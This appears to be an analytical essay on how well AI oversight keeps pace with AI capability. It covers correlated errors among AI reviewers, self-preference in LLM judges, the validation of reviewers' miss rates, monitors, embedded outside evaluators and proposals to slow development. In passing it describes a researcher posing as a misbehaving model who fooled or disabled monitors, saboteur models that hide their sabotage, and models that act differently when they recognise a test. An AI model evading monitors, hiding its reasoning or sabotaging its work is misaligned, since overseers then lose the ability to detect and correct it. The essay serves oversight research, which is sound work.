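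Their main evidence so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which comes from their own evaluation project. In each of two cases, agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original paper's writers then graded the agents' version. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both papers. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers might be hard on a rival answer to their own question. This kind of oversight is also demanding, because it relied on experts who had already worked on exactly the same problem.

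Reviewing an AI's open-ended judgements is difficult too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a group of AI agents' ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Missing that many errors would be alarming in a safety review, though experts may reasonably disagree about teaching quality.

Checkable work, such as programming, and open-ended work probably need different exponents. In programming, people can run the same tests however capable the model that wrote the code is, and models can write more tests as they improve. Oversight capacity could then grow about as fast as demand, at least for the faults that tests detect. In open-ended work, experts may have to judge each new result individually. Suppose oversight starts out adequate for both kinds of work, capability rises tenfold, and α = 1 for both.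 If β is 1 for checkable work and 0.5 for open-ended work, the ratio of capacity to demand stays at 1 for checkable work but falls to 0.32 for open-ended work. With equal demand for both, the average ratio is 0.66, which overstates how well open-ended work is overseen.

How much this matters depends on what people let the models do. While agents are bad at open-ended research, companies have little reason to use their conclusions, and people will keep doing most of the research. Once agents become good enough to be useful, the need for oversight could rise suddenly, well before anyone has a reliable way to check their work. This would be most serious for the tasks in a safety assessment that are hard to supervise.

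## Whether assistants miss the same errors that other models make

Adding AI reviewers increases oversight capacity only if they catch errors that other reviewers miss. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, as happens at Claude Code, the value of the review depends on whether one copy of the model notices what another overlooked.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 1% get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, 6% get past both, even though each reviewer still misses 10% overall.

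Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the table, the first reviewer always misses 10%.

| Second reviewer's miss rate | Correlation between their misses | Faults that both miss |
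|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.56 | 4.2% |
| 30% | 0 | 3% |

A second reviewer that misses 30% of faults, independently of which ones the first reviewer misses, is more useful here than one that misses only 5% but tends to miss the same ones as the first.

The 60% in the illustration is realistic for some AI reviewers. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, could tell true claims from false ones. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When they paired the probes of two models, the less accurate probe accepted, on average, 57% to 61% of the false claims that the more accurate one had accepted.

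The same reasoning applies to a model that reviews another model's work. Its usefulness depends on how often it misses the other model's mistakes, which may be much more often than it misses faults in general. A test that uses human programmers' bugs could therefore make an AI reviewer of AI code look better than it is.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to answer this, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

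CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive score means their mistakes overlap more than that. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how much probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

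*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and similar designs.

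Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the overlap, since two accurate models will both give the right answer when the key is wrong, and both be marked wrong. The trend is still bad news for AI review, because people are likely to rely on it most when models are so good that their mistakes are hard to find.

However, models could become more alike and still let fewer faults through. Suppose two older reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, while two newer ones each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.5. The share of faults that both miss falls from 3.7% to 2.6%, even though the second reviewer now catches only about 48% of what the first one missed, down from 63%.

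Newer models still fail on some of the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Measuring how often pairs of reviewers err together can therefore understate how many faults every reviewer in a large group will miss. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few wrong answer keys would change it noticeably.

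### Similar judges and large panels

AI judges tend to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key, and all nine showed this tendency even after the researchers accounted for how accurate the marked models were. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The effect of similarity was greatest for small judges.

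Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. They underrate more accurate models because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. An overseer weaker than the model it checks would therefore raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

Adding more judges does little to solve this if they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Under a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average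 correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

The nine-member panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Human annotators were more independent, and their votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

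A majority vote can also discard a correct minority view. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Reviewers can recover some of those outvoted answers by investigating any objection instead of waiting for a majority, but this produces more false alarms. The Claude Code team limits false alarms by having agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, though agents that share a blind spot may reject a report of a real bug.

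### When models prefer their own work

A reviewer can also judge work too generously because it produced that work. This is called self-preference, and it differs from a shared blind spot because the reviewer may be able to recognise the same fault in work it did not produce.

Panickssery and colleagues tested for self-preference in 2024 by having models judge summaries. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that such early tests did not separate self-preference from real differences in quality, since a model that writes better summaries than others should prefer its own.

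One way round the problem is to compare a judge's ranking of its own answers with other judges' rankings of them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with eight models that ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model, including those that wrote some of the worst answers, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

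However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found no strong tendency for its three judges to favour models from their own families. Perhaps the task or the scoring instructions left less room for favouritism. Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce this bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased.

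The research group Epoch AI saw self-preference in realistic work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the group gives models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so quality can't explain the preference. The tasks come from a single organisation, but they are much closer to open-ended research than multiple-choice questions are.

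Hiding who wrote something is an obvious precaution, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the judge or another model as the author bias verdicts in both directions. But a model may recognise its own style without a label. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own output more strongly when they recognised it, especially on programming problems. Choosing a different model from the same developer may not be enough either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Among four Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the other model's output in nine of the 12 possible pairings.

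### Why agents on a team let faults through

Sometimes a fault survives because no agent treats it as its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All nine agents ran on the same model, but each had its own context and could not see the others' reasoning.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each run showed which goal the agents had put first. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about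 35 points with two Opus models and 5 points or less with two other models.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the newer models but was also unreliable.

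The best results came from naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. With both measures, the sepsis teams did about as well as single agents. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams using both measures came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored 8 points lower.

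Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents on teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker in the news task. Another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading transcripts, so this evidence also depends on an AI reviewer.

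The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so it can't have succeeded by having different blind spots. It looked at the whole system while the others looked only at their own parts, and it had the authority to act on what it found. A reviewer from the same model family can therefore be useful, at least for faults the model can detect. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

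### When the second reviewer is a person

People are less likely than another model to share a model's blind spots, but they can adopt its mistakes after reading its answer. Recchia and colleagues' first study tested for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Each participant discussed four questions with a model, and the researchers designed the study so that the model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of them.

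With 192 participants, there were 192 cases in which the model was wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%), compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some of these questions may have been misleading for people too, but the discussion clearly did not protect participants from the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants succeeded by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them. Critical questioning therefore corrected about a fifth of the model's errors, even though participants had received advice on how to question it.

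Participants had to commit to an answer before they talked to the model, but this did not keep their judgement independent. People who read arguments for both answers typically about tripled the odds they gave the model's answer, while the others typically raised them fivefold. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

### Which remedies work?

**Different model families.** Companies often hope that a reviewer from another developer will make different mistakes. It does, but only slightly.

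| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mixed benchmarks (Josef Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Error correlation, harder questions (Josef Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Error correlation, probes (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both probes accept (Gorbett and colleagues) | 9.8% | 8.9% |

With another type of probe, pairs of models from different families jointly accepted slightly more false claims than pairs from the same family. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A company would do better to test specific pairs on its own kind of work than to assume that a competitor's model will err independently. Using different models is still worthwhile when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Josef Chen found that a group of different models beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality.

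A reviewer that starts with a fresh context can't be misled by the author's reasoning, so it makes sense for the Claude Code team to start its reviewers this way. But there is only weak evidence that this makes errors independent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, reviews failed even though the agents had separate contexts, though the study did not test a shared context for comparison. Kohli found that rewording the instructions, adding randomness or asking the judges to reason step by step did little to make the panel more independent.

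A reviewer can be given **different information**, meaning evidence that the author did not have or did not use. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, for example, search results helped people without leading them into the model's mistakes. Reading a model's internal activity can also provide such evidence. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced models' stated answers with probes, the share of false claims that both reviewers accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' stated answers. The improvement came from greater accuracy, so it supports using better reviewers but gives little support for giving reviewers different information.

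Checking models' answers for contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two models both answer that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a shared error when both models give the same wrong answer consistently. As models become more consistent, the check will find fewer errors, whether or not the models have become more accurate.

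**Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement** have the strongest case. In Josef Chen's tests, every model in the pool failed the same programming problem 7.9% of the time, and running the code revealed the failure each time. Reviewers with the same misunderstanding as the models that wrote the programs might have approved them all. Machine-checked proofs are similarly independent in mathematics. But such checks only cover what someone has specified. If a model writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can produce a wrong program that passes.

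For work that no program can check, the evidence is stronger for assigning responsibility for the whole system than for adding reviewers. But a safety lead that runs on the same model can't be expected to question an assumption that the model always makes. Bowkis and colleagues fear that one such assumption, a shared theory, could undermine a whole set of safety experiments. Finding those errors would take evidence or expertise from outside the models, and somebody would have to choose a reviewer based on how often it catches the author's actual mistakes.

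## What limits the pace once review is delegated

Even if people no longer read most of the work, the pace of development still partly depends on their hours, because it takes human time to find out whether an AI reviewer deserves trust. A company that chooses its reviewers by how many of the author's mistakes they catch has to measure this first, and again whenever it changes the reviewer. If it came to trust a reviewer completely, it could let that reviewer approve any number of changes.

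### Felt trust and warranted trust

Felt trust is the confidence people have in an assistant, and warranted trust is the confidence that the evidence about its errors supports. Managers act on what they believe, so felt trust sets the pace, but the number of faults that get through depends on the assistant's real miss rate. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty, and managers think their assistant misses 1% of the faults when it really misses 5%. If they let it approve 50,000 changes a week, they will expect five faults to get through each week, but 25 will.

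Impressions from daily use are a weak guide to how much AI helps. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller. People who rely on an AI reviewer probably have even less to go on, because they see the faults it catches but learn about the ones it misses only when something breaks. Chan and colleagues point out that there is also little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

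A confident claim can turn out to be correct even when the evidence offered for it is poor, as with Anthropic's February risk report. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

People can also trust an assistant too little. A team that rereads everything an excellent assistant has checked saves no time by using it.

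### How many changes may pass

The numbers in the next three calculations are illustrative. Suppose a share *f* of changes is faulty, the assistant misses a share *m* of the faults, and the company can accept *E* escaped faults a week. The number of changes it can let through each week is then

N = E / (f × m).

If 1% of changes are faulty, the assistant misses 5% of the faults, and five missed faults a week are acceptable, the company can pass 5 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 10,000 changes a week. This calculation doesn't include human hours. Halving either the miss rate or the share of changes that are faulty doubles the number of changes the company can pass.

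The pace depends as much on how many escapes are acceptable as on the assistant. Five a week may be fine for faults that engineers can undo in minutes. For a fault that does permanent damage, a company might accept one every two years, and the same assistant could then pass only about 19 changes a week.

A miss rate of 5% may also be optimistic. In Anthropic's retrospective test, Claude would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents, though these were probably harder to find than most. If an assistant missed two thirds of all faults, the made-up company could pass only 750 changes a week.

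### What it costs to learn the miss rate

To measure how often an assistant misses faults, a company can give it work with known faults and count how many it overlooks. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all *n* faults is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*m*. So if the assistant misses none of *n* known faults, the company can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. The company therefore needs about 300 known faults to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

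Suppose people have 500 hours a week to prepare cases, and each case takes two hours, including confirming the right answer. The table uses the earlier assumptions that 1% of changes are faulty and that five escapes a week are acceptable.

| Miss rate to rule out | Changes that may pass each week | Known faults needed, with none missed | Time to validate one assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 60 | 0.24 weeks |
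| 1% | 50,000 | 300 | 1.2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 3,000 | 12 weeks |

The human work still grows in proportion to the number of changes, as it did when people read everything, but the company now does it only once for each assistant. Validating the assistant in the bottom row takes 6,000 hours. Having people spend 30 minutes on each of 500,000 changes would take 250,000 hours every week. Delegation therefore saves a lot of human time even if the company validates its assistants carefully.

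The figures in the table apply only if the assistant makes no mistakes in the test. Even an assistant with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% the company wants to rule out, has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 300 faults. After one miss, the company would need about 475 cases in total to support the same claim.

An assistant may need to be validated again when the agent whose work it reviews changes. In an experiment that METR (2026) describes, one model had to notice when another was secretly pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one, and its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A miss rate measured on last year's agents may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

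Old test cases, such as the Claude Code team's collection of past incidents, can help test a new assistant if it did not learn the answers in training. But collecting fresh human findings can take months. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026, and decided in October that it had met the goal. The bounties had other uses, so validation doesn't account for all of those five months, but Anthropic released several new models during that time.

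### How far the overseer falls behind

If a company uses only validated assistants, each one is already somewhat out of date when it starts work. Its lag behind the newest model is

lag = speed of progress × validation time.

Suppose the best models gain 100 points a year on some scale of capability. A new assistant that takes 12 weeks to validate starts 23 points behind them, and one that takes 1.2 weeks starts 2.3 points behind. The lag then grows until the next assistant is ready. If the company validates assistants one after another, at 12 weeks each, the lag reaches 46 points just before each replacement.

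When progress doubles in speed, these lags double. To keep them the same, the company would have to halve the validation time, for instance by raising the human hours from 500 a week to 1,000. Larger lags matter because an overseer is generally less likely to succeed against a model that is further ahead of it.

So human hours may again limit how often a company can replace its assistants. If validation takes 12 weeks, the company can replace them about four times a year. If it also will not use a new author model until a validated assistant can check that model's work, Amdahl's law applies again and the same limit holds for development.

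A company could loosen this limit a good deal by hiring more people to prepare cases in parallel, or by having a model plant the faults. A planted fault is already known, so a person might need only six minutes to check each case. Checking 3,000 cases would then take 300 hours, which is less than a week's work for the made-up company. The limit on replacing assistants is therefore much weaker than the original limit on reading changes, unless the cases that are quick to check are the wrong ones to use.

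### When a perfect score means little

The 3/*n* rule works only if the test cases resemble the faults in real work. Suppose an assistant misses 1% of ordinary faults and half of the subtle ones, and one real fault in five is subtle. If the test contains only ordinary faults, the company will think the miss rate is about 1% when it is 10.8%. At 50,000 changes a week, 54 faults would get through instead of the expected five. Adding thousands more ordinary cases to the test would not reveal the problem.

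Planted faults are especially likely to be unrepresentative. A model can plant only the faults it can generate, and if its errors are correlated with the assistant's, the test may leave out the very faults that the assistant misses. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a test of whether the company's auditing methods could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company. The methods caught an overt saboteur, but that result may not apply to a model that hides its sabotage.

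The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred variations on the same ten bugs may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, and a perfect score on ten cases rules out only miss rates above about 26%.

The test can't include the unrecognised errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, so an assistant could miss all of them and still get a perfect score. Checking past work for errors that review missed would find some of them later, but this takes the most effort of all the ways Chan and colleagues suggest for companies to track oversight.

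A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Even without any plan to deceive, an assistant might look harder for faults when the material resembles an exam. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Anthropic has tried to make the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic for this reason. A company could also put known faults into the ordinary review queue, where the assistant would have less reason to suspect a test, and remove the faults before release.

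Each of these problems makes the true miss rate higher than the measured one. A company that ignores them will base its pace on more trust than its evidence warrants, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### A proof that nobody had to read

For some work, people can avoid estimating a miss rate because they have a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

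Mathematicians certified it the next day. They could do so because it is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof had to meet:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
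3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid, according to several separate checking programs.

Only the first condition requires mathematical judgement, and it concerns just a couple of lines in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, although these depend on other definitions there. The statement is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude had no say in what had to be proved.

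Computers did the rest of the review quickly. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three. The second checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped with both the work and the checking. That is much less of a concern here than in ordinary code review, because the verdict comes from the checkers and anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and rerun the checks. Dozens of people reported compiling the code successfully.

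Trust in the proof thus depends on a correct statement and a small checking program, and neither becomes less reliable when a more capable model writes the proof. The same checkers could verify the next model's proofs without being revalidated, so the overseer would not fall further behind if progress sped up.

However, the checkers don't explain the proof. Mathematicians have assurance that the theorem is true, but they still have to work out the proof's new ideas to gain the understanding that oversight also requires.

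Most AI research also lacks a formal statement that a computer could check. Ordinary software can be partly checked this way. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division uses the language to verify Cedar, its system for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers build a model of the system in Lean, prove that the model is secure, and then test whether the real code behaves like the model, though this test can miss faults. But nobody knows how to write a formal statement of a claim such as "this AI model is not scheming".

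### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Companies that can't prove a model is safe can watch what it does. The simplest monitors read the model's outputs and written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes real monitoring systems that caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving model and fooled or disabled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find such monitors very hard to beat, because the models had to write down their reasoning on hard tasks.

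A monitor that reads written reasoning could miss more as models improve, even if the monitor stays the same. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is another source of evidence. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how models work. It now gives more weight to safety research that could produce results within 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic uses one such method, translating that activity into text, in the monitors it runs on its products. But as of December 2026 the team did not consider such tools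 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This amount of trust seems right for now. A monitor of a model's internal activity can reveal things the model never wrote down, so it is a valuable addition to other checks. But people still have to learn how often it misses bad behaviour, using examples where they already know what the model was doing, and they have to repeat this work when a new model represents things differently. Unlike a proof checker, this kind of monitor needs full statistical validation, and the right answers are harder to establish.

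### Outside evaluators with inside access

A company may have good evidence that its assistants work but be unable to publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In October, Anthropic therefore began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team examines the evidence and publishes its conclusions, so people who can't see the evidence can rely on someone other than the company.

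Inside access also lets evaluators look at more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company, such as by tampering with its successor, long before anyone outside can test it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere it uses a model. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to track such things. One of the three measures it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

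How much trust delegated review warrants depends on its terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Such redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. What METR saw may fully justify its confidence, but the public has to rely largely on METR's judgement.

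Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that would be a mistake because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is hard to answer, since METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it. The worry about independence is weaker, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public.

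OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees, according to a safety researcher interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

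The evaluators are also restricted in what they may publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce but approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The limit on publication is a serious gap for anyone concerned about automated research, because a company may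 use its strongest models for that work before releasing them.

Outside evaluation also takes human hours, and the teams are small. If METR's six people at Anthropic each spent 30 hours a week preparing test cases at two hours a case, a 3,000-case validation would take them 33 weeks. They can audit the company's own validation in much less time, by checking a sample of its cases or looking for kinds of fault it didn't cover. To do more than that and keep up with AI development, they would probably need AI assistants of their own, and someone would have to validate those as well.

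## What this means for arguments about pacing

In 2026, many people who build advanced AI began to argue for pacing it, and several gave weak oversight as a reason. The coupling between oversight capacity and AI capabilities complicates their arguments, because a rule that slows AI development may also delay the AI systems that people would use for oversight.

### What people in the industry proposed

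Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July with 1,224 signatures (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). The signers see a real risk that automated research will advance AI faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They think society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they don't call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which had more than 1,300 signatures by 4 August (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

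Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the letter, went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki wants voluntary safety policies to become standards that companies must meet before continuing development.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to start improving capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that large groups of AI agents acting on their own might seize control of the internet, possibly within six months. But *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out that Anthropic committed to only one of the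 plan's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were requests to everyone else.

Fist and Khan would slow only some automated research, and only if it proved necessary. Governments would first set thresholds for research activities likely to pose severe risks. They would then encourage companies to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety research, defences against misuse, and practical uses of AI.

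| Proposal | What it assumes about oversight |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Extra time would make oversight stronger |
| Pachocki | Oversight methods improve along with AI in general, but not reliably enough for development at full speed |
| Amodei | Risk prevention can keep up if capabilities improve more slowly |
| Fist and Khan | Researchers can identify the dangerous activities, and the resources moved out of them can make AI safer |

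### "Go no faster than people can review"

When people read everything, this rule sets a definite speed. Once assistants do some of the reviewing, a company can go faster by delegating more to them. The hypothetical company with 3,000 reviewing hours a week could clear 6,000 or 600,000 changes in that week, depending on how much it delegated. The rule therefore needs a limit other than reading speed.

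| Repaired rule | What limits the pace | How a company could defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until people have validated an overseer for the new model | The time validation takes | Use easy or unrepresentative tests |
| Keep the newest model within a set distance of the best validated overseer | The permitted gap and the time validation takes | Measure the gap on a scale that has little to do with oversight |
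| Reserve certain decisions for people | The time people need for each decision | Approve whatever an AI system recommends, or take fewer and larger steps |

Anthropic has adopted a simple rule similar to the validation rule. For 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei (2026) announced this waiting period on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

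This rule sets a fixed wait, whatever people learn during it. On the earlier illustrative figures, two weeks would be enough to show that an assistant misses fewer than 1% of faults, but showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take 12 weeks. A true validation rule would make the company wait until the overseer passed.

The wait would also slow development very little at first. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes capabilities research 20% faster than the last one did. If the company uses the old model for the first 14 days, it makes about 4% less progress over those 60 days. If new models arrive every 20 days, the loss rises to about 12%. The rule therefore slows development more as development accelerates, which is sensible for a rule meant to limit its speed.

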